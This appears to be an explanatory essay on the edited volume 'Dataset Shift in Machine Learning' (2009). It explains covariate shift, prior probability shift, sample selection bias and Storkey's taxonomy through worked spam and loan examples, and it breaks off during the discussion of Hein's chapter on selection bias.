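# Dataset Shift in Machine Learning (MIT Press, 2009) as a teaching text

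## The book, the workshop it came from, and the terms it uses

*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (MIT Press, 2009) is a collection of research chapters edited by Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela, Masashi Sugiyama, Anton Schwaighofer and Neil D. Lawrence. Its subject is the problem that a predictive model often has to work on data that differ from the data it learned from. A learning method takes examples, each an input x paired with its correct output y, and fits a rule that predicts y for new inputs. Textbook methods assume that the examples and the later cases come from the same probability distribution. The editors set out to drop that assumption and analyze the consequences.

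The book has eleven chapters in four parts. Part I introduces the subject, with one chapter by Amos Storkey, a machine learning researcher at Edinburgh, and one by the philosopher David Corfield. Matthias Hein, Lars Kai Hansen and Shai Ben-David wrote the theoretical chapters of Part II. The five chapters of Part III present algorithms and take up more than half the pages. Part IV is a single short chapter in which five contributors give their opinions.

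The volume belongs to MIT Press's Neural Information Processing series. In the series foreword, Michael I. Jordan and Thomas Dietterich say that the workshop collections are "built around pedagogical introductory chapters". That description fits Storkey's chapter best. Storkey calls it an illustrative introduction, says it does not attempt a systematic literature review, and offers a way of organizing the field. Most of the rest of the book is research writing for people who already know some statistics.

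### The workshop

The book began as a one-day workshop at the 2006 Neural Information Processing Systems conference (then called NIPS, now NeurIPS). The book's four editors organized the workshop, which took place in Whistler, British Columbia, on Saturday, December 9. NeurIPS's *2006 Workshops* (2006) lists three hours of talks from 7:30 in the morning and three more from 3:30 in the afternoon, with a five-hour break between them. In *Back from NIPS 2006*, Corfield (2006) describes skiing between the workshop sessions and reports that the organizers wanted talks that would provoke discussion, not a miniature conference.

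Most of the people who later wrote chapters were at the workshop. VideoLectures' *NIPS Workshops, Whistler 2006* (2006) has recordings of Storkey, Hein, Hansen, Ben-David and Sugiyama, each speaking on a subject that later became a chapter, and a ten-minute introduction by Quiñonero-Candela. Alex Smola's talk, *Using features of probability distributions to achieve covariate shift* (2007), covers a similar subject to chapter 8, which he wrote with Arthur Gretton and others.

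The workshop had a narrower topic than the book. In *Learning when test and training inputs have different distributions*, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues described the case where the distribution of inputs changes but the relation of outputs to inputs does not. They wanted to find out when it helps to address that difference explicitly, and to identify sensible ways to do so. The book covers any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs.

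It also needed firmer terms, because usage in 2006 was loose. At that year's conference, *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift* (Sugiyama and Storkey, 2006) used "covariate shift" for any situation in which training and test data have different distributions. *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (Huang, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) called the same general situation "sample selection bias". The book treats these as two different things, though its chapters still differ on exactly where the boundary lies.

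### The assumption, and why spam breaks it

A learning method typically picks a rule with a low average loss on the training examples, where the loss is a number measuring how bad a prediction is. As the examples accumulate, the average loss of any fixed rule approaches its expected loss under the distribution that produced them. If later cases come from the same distribution, good performance on many examples is evidence of good performance later. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues pointed out in announcing the workshop that many proofs of consistency, the property that a learned rule approaches the best available one as data grow, depend on this step. If later cases come from a different distribution, the average still converges, but to the expected loss on a population the model will no longer be used on.

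The editors use email spam as an example. Suppose a sophisticated filter took a few years to develop. It learned from the spam of those years, but spammers have since changed what they send, partly in response to filters like this one. The proportion of email that is spam may also have changed. In chapter 10, Globerson and colleagues add that a word that strongly indicated spam in the training mail may not appear in the new mail. Collecting more of the old mail would not help much, because a larger sample reduces the random error in the estimates but not the mismatch between old and new mail.

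### The terms, on one small example

Write p(x, y) for the joint distribution, the probability that a case has input x and output y. It factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y),

where p(y|x) is the probability of y given x. *Dataset shift* means that p(x, y) differs between training and test, and the subscripts tr and te mark the two versions. In *covariate shift* only the input distribution p(x) changes, while p(y|x) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input). In *prior probability shift* only the output distribution p(y) changes, while p(x|y) stays the same. Later work calls this label shift.

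The difference is easier to see with an invented mail stream, in which x indicates only whether a message contains a link and y indicates whether it is spam.

| | Training | Test, covariate shift | Test, prior probability shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(link, spam) | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| p(link, not spam) | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| p(no link, spam) | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| p(no link, not spam) | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
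| p(link) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| p(spam) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| p(spam), given a link | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| p(spam), given no link | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| p(link), given spam | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| p(link), given not spam | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

The two test columns have the same four joint probabilities, with two of them swapped. A message with a link is still spam four times out of five under the covariate shift, but only half the time under the prior probability shift. In the last column there are fewer spammers, but spammers and honest senders each use links as often as before.

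The *Bayes classifier* picks the most probable class at each input, and no other rule has a lower error rate. On the training mail it flags every message with a link, passes the rest, and gets 20% of messages wrong. The covariate shift leaves that rule optimal. After the prior probability shift, a message with a link is equally likely to be spam or not, and if the share of spam fell any further, the best rule would be to flag nothing.

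*Unlabeled test data* are inputs from the test distribution without their correct outputs, such as this morning's mail before anyone has sorted it. They give information about p(x) in the test environment, but on their own they are not enough to tell which kind of shift has happened. Suppose 32% of the new messages contain links. Spam then makes up 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.68 × 0.2 = 39.2% of the new mail if only p(x) has changed, but 20% if only p(y) has changed, as in the last column.

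*Capacity* is how wide a range of functions a model family can fit. A *misspecified model* is a family that does not contain the true relation between inputs and outputs. In the mail example, a family with two adjustable numbers, one spam probability for messages with links and one for messages without, can represent the true p(y|x) in every column. A cruder family that gives every message the same spam probability is misspecified. Its best probability is 0.50 for the training mail and 0.32 after the covariate shift. A change in the inputs alone therefore changes the best fit in the cruder family but not in the two-number family.

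The usual repair is the *importance weight*, the ratio of test density to training density at an input:

w(x) = p_te(x) / p_tr(x).

For the covariate shift in the table it is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for messages with links and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the others. The weighted share of spam in the training mail is then 0.4 × 0.40 + 1.6 × 0.10 = 0.32, which is the right answer for the new mail. The same holds for any loss L(x, y), because

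Σ w(x) p_tr(x) p(y|x) L(x, y) = Σ p_te(x) p(y|x) L(x, y),

with both sums over all pairs of x and y. Hidetoshi Shimodaira built an estimator on this identity in 2000, and much of Part III descends from it. The identity requires p(y|x) to be the same in training and test. Under the prior probability shift the input weights come out as 0.64 and 1.36, and they give a spam share of 39.2% when the truth is 20%.

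The weights also require the training distribution's *support*, the set of inputs it can produce, to cover the test distribution's support. If the new mail includes a kind of attachment that no training message could have had, p_tr(x) is zero for those messages and the ratio is undefined. Hein writes that no useful prediction is possible in such a region without further assumptions about how the training and test data arose.

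*Sample selection bias* is about the cause of a difference. Training examples enter the sample through a selection process that makes them unrepresentative of the test population. One of Hein's examples is a questionnaire about income that richer people are less likely to answer. If v = 1 marks a case that enters the training sample, then

p_tr(x, y) = p(v=1|x, y) p(x, y) / p(v=1).

Storkey's printed version omits the division by p(v=1), so a student who checks it will find that the probabilities do not sum to one. When selection depends on x alone, the selection term cancels out of p(y|x) and the result is covariate shift. When it depends on y alone, the term cancels out of p(x|y) and the result is prior probability shift. Hein counts all of these as sample selection bias. Storkey uses that name only for selection that depends on y, and regards selection on x alone as simple covariate shift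 without bias. Readers need to notice that the meaning of "sample selection bias" changes between chapters 1 and 3.

### Conditional and generative models

A conditional model describes p(y|x) but not p(x). A generative model describes the joint distribution p(x, y), so one can draw artificial data from it, and it may include hidden variables. Storkey reports an informal consensus that conditional models usually predict with lower error, because fitting them never sacrifices accuracy on p(y|x) to better fit inputs that are always known anyway. He adds that this is not a hard rule, and a generative model may do better when it correctly describes how the data were generated.

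For the mail stream, a conditional model stores two numbers, 0.80 and 0.20. A generative model in the form p(x|y) p(y) stores the rate of links in spam, the rate of links in other mail, and the share of spam, and Bayes' rule turns these into p(y|x). Under the covariate shift, the conditional model's two numbers remain correct. Under the prior probability shift, both are wrong, while the generative model needs only a new value for the share of spam. When that share falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the probability of spam given a link becomes 0.16/(0.16 + 0.16) = 0.5. The two models agree on the training mail, so that mail can't be used to tell which one will remain correct after a shift. This is why Storkey warns that success in a static setting does not establish that a conditional model is valid under shift.

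He uses "generative" for any model of the joint distribution, including one in the form p(y|x) p(x), and "unconditional" for every other way of factoring it.

Support vector machines and kernels recur throughout the book. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them, with a penalty for each training point that falls inside the margin or on the wrong side. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and using one allows the boundary to be curved.

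A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Conditioning on the training data gives a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty at every new input. The choice of methods reflects when the book was written. Corfield wrote after the workshop that most of his colleagues in Tübingen used these two methods, and that neural networks had seemed outdated, although a new way of training deep ones was reviving interest.

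### What the editors wanted from the chapters, and what a student gets

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues name three recurring themes in the preface. One is model capacity. They ask whether a conditional model that is true, or sufficiently rich, escapes the effects of shift altogether. The mail example suggests that it does under covariate shift, but the rich family in that example has only two numbers to estimate. With thousands of possible inputs and a limited sample, a rich model is harder to estimate accurately, and several contributors disagree about how much that matters.

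The editors also ask whether some projection of the data, meaning a reduced or transformed set of features, can make training and test inputs look alike while preserving the information needed for prediction. Deleting the link feature, for example, would make the old and new mail identical to the filter, but would leave no information for classifying it. The editors' remaining theme is reweighting, both of the likelihood that a method maximizes when it fits a model and of cross-validation, which scores a model on portions of the training data held back from fitting.

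The book's main attraction for a student is having definitions, proofs, algorithms and open disagreement in one place, with a shared bibliography and index. It is not self-contained. For example, Storkey refers readers who do not know Gaussian processes to the 2006 textbook by Carl Rasmussen and Christopher Williams. The table of contents lists no exercises or software. The book does include procedures, such as Globerson and colleagues' pseudocode for their classifier, but students have to write the programs themselves. Hansen's simulation, which fits a straight line to noisy samples of sin(x)/x, would make a good exercise, though the teacher would have to choose the noise level because Hansen does not state it.

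Notation varies more between chapters than the three-page list at the back suggests. The letter s stands for a source of data in Storkey's chapter and for selection into the training sample in Hein's, though Hein supplies a two-line dictionary between his symbols and those in the rest of the book. Hein labels the classes −1 and +1, while Ben-David uses 0 and 1. The list reserves h for the VC dimension, a standard measure of capacity, but Ben-David uses d for that and h for a predictor. He also calls the training and test tasks P_tr and P_te in his definitions, then T and G in his first lemma. Readers who already know the material can sort this out easily, but a beginner would benefit from keeping a table of symbols from chapter to chapter.

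## Storkey's six kinds of difference between training and test data

In the book's first chapter, Storkey sorts dataset shift into six kinds according to the process that produces the data. Four have "shift" in their names (simple covariate, prior probability, domain and source component shift), and the other two are sample selection bias and imbalanced data. He draws a causal graph for each kind, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. A darker node marks what differs between training and test data.

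The direction of the arrows matters because of how he thinks about change. While nothing changes, both ways of factoring p(x, y) describe the data equally well. Storkey treats a shift as an intervention on one of the variables, which may be a hidden one. If x causes y, an intervention on x changes p(x) and leaves p(y|x) alone. If y causes x, an intervention on y changes p(y) and leaves p(x|y) alone. But Bayes' rule gives

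p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x),

so p(y|x) normally changes as well. This is the causal argument behind Storkey's warning that a conditional model's success in a static setting does not establish that it will hold after a shift.

### Simple covariate shift

In covariate shift, the graph has one arrow, from x to y, and the distribution of x changes. Storkey's example is the risk of lung cancer in five years (y), given a person's recent smoking habits (x). Future cancer cannot have caused today's habits, so the arrow must run from habits to cancer. If a government bans smoking in public, fewer people smoke heavily, but someone with given habits has the same risk as before, so Storkey would keep using the same p(y|x). Several other contributors dispute his view that covariate shift calls for no change of model.

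Storkey sets passive smoking aside in a footnote, but it affects the example. A ban would also reduce the smoke that people breathe from others, so the risk for someone with the same smoking habits would fall. Whether a change is pure covariate shift therefore depends on which causes x includes.

### Prior probability shift

Here the arrow runs from y to x, and p(y) changes between the training and test data. Storkey's example is a naive Bayes spam filter, which estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in other mail, treats the words as independent within each class, and applies Bayes' rule. If the new share of spam is known, the filter can keep the learned p(x|y) and replace the old p(y) with the new one.

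The same correction works for a filter that outputs only p(y|x). Bayes' rule gives p_tr(x|y) = p_tr(y|x) p_tr(x) / p_tr(y), and p(x|y) is the same in the test environment. After substitution p_tr(x) cancels, which leaves

p_te(y|x) = p_tr(y|x) r(y) / Σ_y′ p_tr(y′|x) r(y′), where r(y) = p_te(y) / p_tr(y).

Suppose a filter trained on mail that was 50% spam gives a message a 0.8 probability of being spam. If only 10% of mail is now spam, r is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for spam and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for other mail. Multiplying the filter's probabilities by these values gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for spam and 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36 for other mail, so the corrected probability of spam is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or about 0.31. A filter that blocks anything above 0.5 should now let the message through. The calculation assumes that the 0.8 was calibrated, meaning that 80% of the training messages with that output were spam.

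Often nobody knows the new share. Storkey then treats it as an unknown parameter θ with a prior distribution p(θ), and uses the unlabeled test inputs x_1, …, x_n to update it:

p(θ | x_1, …, x_n) ∝ p(θ) ∏_i Σ_y p_tr(x_i|y) p(y|θ).

The prior enters only once, although his equation, read literally, includes it once per message. To classify a message, he averages the corrected probabilities over this posterior distribution of θ.

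In the mail stream from the previous section, links occur in 80% of spam and 20% of other mail, so if a share θ of the mail is spam, the probability of a link is 0.2 + 0.6θ. Suppose 32 of 100 new messages contain links. That outcome is about 750 times as probable if θ is 0.2 as if θ is still 0.5. With a flat prior, the posterior centers near 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.08. With 10,000 messages in the same proportion, the standard deviation would be about 0.008. If spam and other mail contained links equally often, the likelihood would be the same for every θ, and the posterior would equal the prior.

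Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, object that Storkey's method requires an explicit estimate of p(x|y), which may not be feasible when x has many dimensions, as an image does. Their method needs only a classifier's predictions. If a filter flags 80% of spam and 20% of other mail, and it flags 32% of the new mail, then 0.8θ + 0.2(1 − θ) = 0.32, which again gives θ = 0.2. With more classes, this becomes a system of linear equations whose coefficients come from the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier predicts each class for each true class. The classifier can be biased or badly calibrated, as long as the matrix is invertible.

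Their objection is weaker than it looks. The substitution used above turns each sum in Storkey's posterior into p_tr(x_i) Σ_y p_tr(y|x_i) p(y|θ) / p_tr(y), and the factor p_tr(x_i) does not depend on θ. Anyone with a calibrated classifier can therefore compute the posterior without modeling the inputs. Marco Saerens and colleagues had in effect used this in 2002, in a method that *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes as maximum likelihood with the classifier's outputs in place of the true probabilities. The method starts with a guess of the class shares, corrects every output using that guess, averages the corrected outputs to get the next guess, and repeats. On the mail stream, a first guess of 0.5 becomes 0.392, then 0.325, and settles at 0.2.

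RLLS, a later label-shift estimator, is a regularized form of the confusion-matrix method. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) favors the Saerens procedure with recalibrated outputs. Other estimators put a prior on the class shares, as in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025). LEIP, from Zhang, Batista and Kanhere's *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), starts from the class shares among the most confident predictions and updates them one example at a time. Zhang and colleagues report that it beat the Saerens procedure on two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. All these methods assume, as Storkey did, that p(x|y) has not changed.

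### Sample selection bias

The graph has an arrow from x to y and arrows from both into the selection variable v, which is 1 for cases that enter the training sample. The test data are the whole population. As in the previous section, multiplying each joint probability by p(v=1|x, y) and dividing by p(v=1) gives the training distribution.

Suppose a population of mail has the four joint probabilities from the earlier training column: 0.40 for spam with a link, 0.10 for other mail with a link, 0.10 for spam without a link and 0.40 for other mail without one. Users label all the spam that has a link, but only half of everything else. Multiplying each probability by the fraction labeled gives 0.40, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20. These sum to 0.70, which is p(v=1), and dividing by that sum gives the labeled sample's probabilities of 0.57, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.29. The probability of spam given a link and the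 probability of a link given spam are both 0.80 in the population and 0.89 in the labeled sample. The conditional part therefore changes in both factorings of the distribution, so neither of the simpler corrections applies.

Storkey gives many examples. A street survey misses people with poor mobility. A roadside measurement of speed catches too many fast drivers because they pass the point more often. Someone who cleans a set of handwritten characters may throw out the illegible ones, which are more common for some letters than for others. He also counts regression to the mean as an example. If officials pick the regions with the worst rates of an illness, intervene, and measure again, the rates will tend to fall even if the intervention did nothing, because those regions looked worst partly by chance.

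The remedy he describes goes back to James Heckman's work in the 1970s. It assumes that y = f(x) + ε and that a case is selected when another random quantity ν exceeds a threshold g(x). If ε and ν are jointly Gaussian and ν has mean zero and variance one, the average of y among the selected cases at x is

f(x) + c φ(g(x)) / (1 − Φ(g(x))),

where c is the covariance of ε and ν, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. An ordinary regression on the selected cases mistakes the extra term for part of f. In an income survey where people with unexpectedly high incomes tend not to answer, c is negative and the regression underestimates income. If c is zero the term disappears, and Storkey regards what remains as simple covariate shift.

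Moreno-Torres (2013) describes the usual two-step procedure in *Dataset Shift in Classification*. The first step is to fit a model of selection. The second is to compute the fraction in the formula for each case and add it to the regression as another input. Fitting the selection model requires the inputs of the rejected cases, but not their outputs. Lenders have these inputs because they keep rejected applications. The method works poorly if the same variables predict both selection and the outcome, because the added input may then nearly duplicate what is already in the regression.

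### Imbalanced data

When a lender wants to predict loan defaults, they may be so rare that a training set with enough of them would be too large to process. The lender usually solves this by discarding most of the good loans. Storkey's graph for this case has an arrow into v from y but not from x. The modeler knows the selection probabilities because the selection was deliberate.

Suppose 1% of loans default, and the modeler keeps every default and one in 99 of the good loans, so that half the training set is defaults. The modeler can correct the predictions by dividing each class's predicted probability by the probability that a loan in that class was kept, then rescaling so that the results sum to 1. A predicted default probability of 0.8 becomes 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 99), or about 0.04. If the model has the form p(x|y) p(y), the modeler only needs to put the true default rate back into p(y).

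Storkey remarks that people often skip this correction, sometimes because the uncorrected classifier appears to do better. He explains that the costs of errors are also unequal. An uncorrected output of 0.5 corresponds here to a true probability of 0.01, so a lender who refuses every loan above that cutoff is acting as if a missed default cost 99 times as much as a wrongly refused loan. That ratio may be roughly right for some lenders, but the sampling scheme is a poor reason to choose it. Storkey recommends an explicit loss function, which also reduces the training effort spent on moving common cases from 0.90 to 0.99 when the decision would be the same either way.

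### Domain shift

In domain shift, the meaning of the measurements changes between training and test. The graph has an unobserved variable x0 with arrows to y and to the recorded input x, and the map F from x0 to x changes. Storkey's examples include prices under inflation, where x0 is the value in yen at a fixed date, and photographs from cameras with different settings. The distribution p(y|x) changes even though p(y|x0) stays the same, because the same recorded number now stands for a different x0.

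The remedy is to estimate the map and undo it. For photographs, Storkey uses gamma correction, which raises each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, to some power. If the median brightness is 0.50 in one camera's pictures and 0.25 in another's, squaring the first camera's brightness values makes the medians equal. In practice one would choose the power that best matches the whole distribution of pixel values. This requires no labels, but the two cameras must have photographed similar scenes. If the second camera's pictures are darker only because the objects were darker, the brightness values were already comparable, and the correction would introduce an error.

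### Source component shift

In source component shift, the data come from several sources whose proportions or strengths change between training and test. Storkey thinks it may be the most common form of dataset shift. For example, a retailer buys the same product from several factories, and the amount from each varies with the supply chain. Similarly, the traffic on a university network depends on which groups of students are around. In the graph, a hidden variable s represents the source and has arrows to x and y, and s changes between training and test. There are three variants.

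In *mixture component shift*, each case comes from one unseen source. The joint distribution is p(x, y) = Σ_s p(s) p(x, y|s), and only p(s) changes. Suppose 2% of the products from one factory are defective and 10% from another. A retailer that buys equally from both gets 6% defects, and one that buys four fifths of its stock from the worse factory gets 8.4%, although neither factory has changed. If x included the name of the factory, p(y|x) would be the same for both retailers, and this would be covariate shift. Storkey similarly observes that modeling the shift matters less the more easily x separates the sources.

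In *factor component shift* the joint distribution is a product of influences,

p(x, y) = (1/Z) exp(Σ_k α_k Φ_k(x, y)),

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Each function Φ_k keeps its form while its strength α_k changes. One factor might tie links to spam, for example, and the tie might become weaker.

In *mixing component shift*, each observation is an average over many draws from the sources, such as the average response to an advertisement in a district with a mixed population. The data don't show the individual draws. The expected value of an observation at x is Σ_s p(s|x) μ_s, where μ_s is the mean for source s, so it changes when the makeup of the population changes.

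For mixture component shift, Storkey works out a complete method, following the mixture regression that Sugiyama and Storkey presented in 2006. It assumes that the training data come from two sources, only one of which also occurs in the test data. Each source has a mixture of Gaussians for its inputs and a Gaussian process for its outputs. An iterative algorithm alternates between estimating the probability that each training point came from each source and refitting both Gaussian processes. If a point belongs to a source with probability α, the regression for that source raises the point's noise variance from σ² to σ²/α, so points that probably came from the other source have little influence. The unlabeled test inputs help to identify the source that occurs in the test data, and that source's Gaussian process makes the predictions. Storkey acknowledges that the algorithm can stop at a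 poor local solution, that the number of mixture components is hard to choose, and that an ordinary Gaussian process may do better when there is no shift.

### How well the list works as a taxonomy

The six kinds overlap. Imbalanced data is the clearest case, since Storkey describes it both as sample selection bias with a known bias and as prior probability shift with a known shift. It is distinct because the modeler caused the shift and has the numbers needed to reverse it.

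He also shows how to rewrite selection bias as source component shift, by treating all cases with the same selection probability as one source. In the example of the labeled mail, spam with a link is one source, with selection probability 1 and a 0.40 share of the population. All other mail is the second source, with selection probability 0.5 and a 0.60 share. Multiplying each share by its selection probability gives 0.40 and 0.30, so the sources make up 57% and 43% of the training sample. Within each source, the distribution of x and y is the same in training and test. But Storkey calls the relationship not very natural and keeps the two kinds separate, because source component shift is a change in the causes, whereas selection bias is a change in the measurement process.

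A single application can also show several kinds at once. In spam filtering, the share of spam changes, spammers change their wording, users label an unrepresentative part of their mail, and different groups of spammers come and go. The correction from 0.8 to 0.31 handles only the change in the share, and is wrong if the wording has changed too. The list is therefore more useful as a set of causal explanations to check against an application than as a set of exclusive classes, and checking them requires some knowledge of where the data came from.

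In 2012 Moreno-Torres and four co-authors published a revision, which Moreno-Torres reprints in his thesis. They separate the kinds of shift from their causes, and distinguish problems where x causes y, as in credit card fraud, from those where y causes x, as in medical diagnosis. They define covariate shift only for problems where x causes y, and prior probability shift only for those where y causes x. They reclassify sample selection bias as a cause of shift, along with environments that change over time or between places. They also add *concept shift*, in which the relation between x and y changes. If x causes y, p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same; if y causes x, p(x|y) changes while p(y) stays the same. They call shifts in which both distributions change "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve".

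This is tidier, and such short lists have become common. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), for instance, lists concept shift, covariate shift and prior probability shift. But these lists leave out useful detail, because "concept shift" names a change in p(y|x) without its mechanism. Storkey's domain shift also changes p(y|x), but its graph suggests how to handle the change.

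The rule that covariate shift occurs only where x causes y is also too strict. Suppose a hospital picks patients for a study by their symptoms (x) alone. The disease (y) causes the symptoms, but among patients with the same symptoms, selection does not depend on the disease, so p(y|x) is the same in the study as in the population. The revised scheme itself allows selection on x to produce covariate shift, without limiting this to one causal direction.

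Students should take the definitions from the body of the 2012 paper, not its conclusion. The conclusion defines prior probability shift as a change in p(y) with p(y|x) unchanged, whereas the earlier definition correctly keeps p(x|y) unchanged. Since p(y) = Σ_x p(y|x) p(x), p(y) can change under the conclusion's definition only if p(x) changes, which makes it a covariate shift. The same error appears in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025). The conclusion also uses "dataset shift" only for cases the other terms don't cover, although the paper introduces it as the general term.

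One of the paper's examples, meant to show a covariate shift that moves the best boundary between two classes, has a related problem. The classes center on −1.5 and 1.5 in the training data, and on −1.5 and 0.5 in the test data. The best boundary lies where p(y|x) is one half, so it can't move under covariate shift, which leaves p(y|x) fixed. In the example, p(y|x) changes because one class has moved.

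### Causal and anticausal prediction

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, give a reason for expecting one factor to change without the other. They assume that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect, p(effect|cause), contains no information about the distribution of the cause, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. Predicting an effect from its cause is *causal* prediction, and a change in the distribution of the inputs then gives covariate shift. Predicting a cause from its effect is *anticausal* prediction, and a change in the distribution of the outputs then gives prior probability shift. Their example of anticausal prediction is reading a handwritten digit, where the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image.

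Schölkopf and colleagues credit Storkey with describing both cases, and they add conditions for solving harder ones. For instance, the new inputs determine the new p(y) only if no two distributions of y would produce the same distribution of x. With finitely many classes and inputs, this means the columns of the table of p(x|y) must be linearly independent. The mail stream meets this condition if spam and other mail contain links at different rates.

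They also warn that under covariate shift the learned rule may need adapting even though p(y|x) is unchanged, because with limited data a learner may select a simple function that fits well only where training inputs were common.

Schölkopf and colleagues offer indirect evidence for the independence assumption. If p(x) carries no information about p(y|x) in causal prediction, then extra unlabeled inputs from the same distribution should not help there, though they may help in anticausal prediction. In published regression results that they reanalyzed, unlabeled data reduced the error on all seven datasets they judged anticausal (p = 0.0156) and had no significant benefit on the nine they judged causal (p = 0.65). These results fit the assumption but give it only modest support, because the researchers sorted the datasets by their own judgment and 0.0156 is the smallest p-value a two-sided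 test of this kind can give with seven datasets.

Many real inputs include both causes and effects of y. A doctor who wants to know whether a patient has lung cancer may look at smoking history, which is a cause, and a cough, which is an effect. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) deals with this situation. If smoking becomes rarer and the mechanisms stay fixed, p(cancer) falls, but the probability of cancer given both smoking history and cough stays the same, because the doctor observes the cause that changed. If cancer becomes rarer for a reason the doctor does not observe, that probability does change. The effect of a shift therefore depends on where it enters the causal graph, and a single arrow between x and y is only the simplest case.

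More recent theory also allows both changes together. In *factorizable joint shift*, the ratio p_te(x, y) / p_tr(x, y) is a function of x times a function of y. It reduces to covariate shift if the function of y is constant, and to prior probability shift if the function of x is constant. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that critics have found neither assumption sufficient on its own for common tasks.

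### Finding out whether there is a shift

Near the end of his chapter, Storkey advises including a no-shift model among the small set of candidates, unless a particular shift is certain in advance. A model that allows for shift can do worse than an ordinary one when no shift has occurred, because the extra freedom gives it more ways to overfit and its fitting procedure may have flaws.

He also says that a practitioner would be negligent not to check a model in the environment where it will be used, which requires some correct outputs from there. Even a few are very informative. In the previous section, 32% of the new messages had links, which was consistent with spam making up either 39.2% or 20% of the mail. If someone reads 20 of the new messages with links, on average 16 will be spam if only p(x) has changed, and 10 if only p(y) has. Someone who infers covariate shift when 14 or more are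 spam, and a change in p(y) otherwise, would be wrong less than 10% of the time in either case. Storkey allows an exception for single predictions about the future, such as an election forecast, where the pollster learns how the population votes only when it is too late.

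## Hein on sample selection bias

A bank wants to predict whether a loan applicant will repay. It has repayment records only for customers whose loans it approved, and these customers are normally a biased sample of all applicants. In the book's third chapter, *Binary classification under sample selection bias*, Hein (2008) uses this example and asks when a classifier trained on such a sample still makes the right decisions for the whole population.

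The answer depends on how the bank chose. Suppose it applied a formula to the application form, and x contains everything on the form. Applicants with the same x then had the same chance of approval whether or not they would have repaid, so p(y|x) is the same for approved customers as for all applicants. Now suppose loan officers also relied on their impressions from an interview, which the bank did not record. If those impressions helped predict repayment, approved customers repay more often than rejected applicants with the same x would have. A classifier trained on the approved customers will then overestimate how likely applicants are to repay, and adding more records of the same kind will not correct the error.

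### Heckman's correction

Econometricians had worked on the second situation since the 1970s. In Heckman's model from the previous section, selection adds the term c φ(g(x)) / (1 − Φ(g(x))) to the average outcome f(x), where c is the covariance between the outcome noise ε and the selection noise ν. Heckman assumed that the noise is Gaussian and that f and g are linear.

Suppose the outcome is the amount repaid, income has no effect on it, and c is $500. The bank approves 84% of applicants with high incomes and 50% of those with low incomes. The extra term is about $140 for the first group and $400 for the second. A regression on approved customers would therefore find that people with low incomes repay $260 more, because they had to make a better impression to get a loan.

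Heckman's 1979 paper, reprinted as *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (2013), gives the two-stage estimator outlined in the previous section. Heckman received half of the 2000 economics prize for his methods for analyzing selective samples (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel 2000*). The correction can change a study's conclusion. Winship and Mare (1992) describe research on whether scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, predict graduation. The scores seem to predict little within a college, but they strongly predict graduation once the analysis includes the stages of selection between taking the test and attending college.

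Winship and Mare also explain that the estimator needs ν to be normally distributed, both for the first-stage model of selection and for the formula φ/(1 − Φ). The expected value of ε must be linear in ν, but the distribution of ε does not otherwise matter. To keep the correction from nearly duplicating the other inputs, analysts usually need a variable that affects selection but not the outcome, such as which loan officer happened to handle the application.

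The bank can't check the joint distribution of ε and ν directly, because it never sees the outcomes of rejected applicants. Hein doubts that such assumptions often hold in real data, and examines what one can conclude without them.

### Four kinds of selection

The central quantity is p(v=1|x, y), the probability that a case with input x and label y enters the training sample. Storkey's v replaces Hein's s here because Hein also uses s(x) for an index defined below. + and − stand for Hein's labels +1 and −1.

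Random selection causes no shift. Selection on x alone gives covariate shift, where statisticians call the missing labels "missing at random", and selection on y alone gives prior probability shift. Instead of rescaling the probabilities, as in the previous section, one can correct for selection on y by moving the classifier's threshold from one half to

γ = p(v=1|+) / (p(v=1|+) + p(v=1|−)).

In the previous section's sample of loans, which contained every default and one in 99 of the good loans, the threshold for predicting a default would be 1/(1 + 1/99) = 0.99. In the general case, where selection depends on both x and y, no single threshold is right for every x.

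Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, had already distinguished the same four cases. She considers selection on x the most important for classification in practice, and advises including in x every variable that affects selection, even if it has no direct effect on the outcome. For the bank, this would mean recording the officers' impressions. Her paper is about selection on x, although Storkey's chapter cites it as a study of selection on y alone. She writes that in the general case there is no hope of learning the relation between inputs and labels without further information about what controlled the selection, but Hein's analysis shows that a learner can sometimes still get the decision right.

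### When training data can be a selected sample

Not every shift can be the result of selection. The test population consists of selected and unselected cases, so

p_te(x, y) = p(v=1) p_tr(x, y) + p(v=0) p(x, y|v=0).

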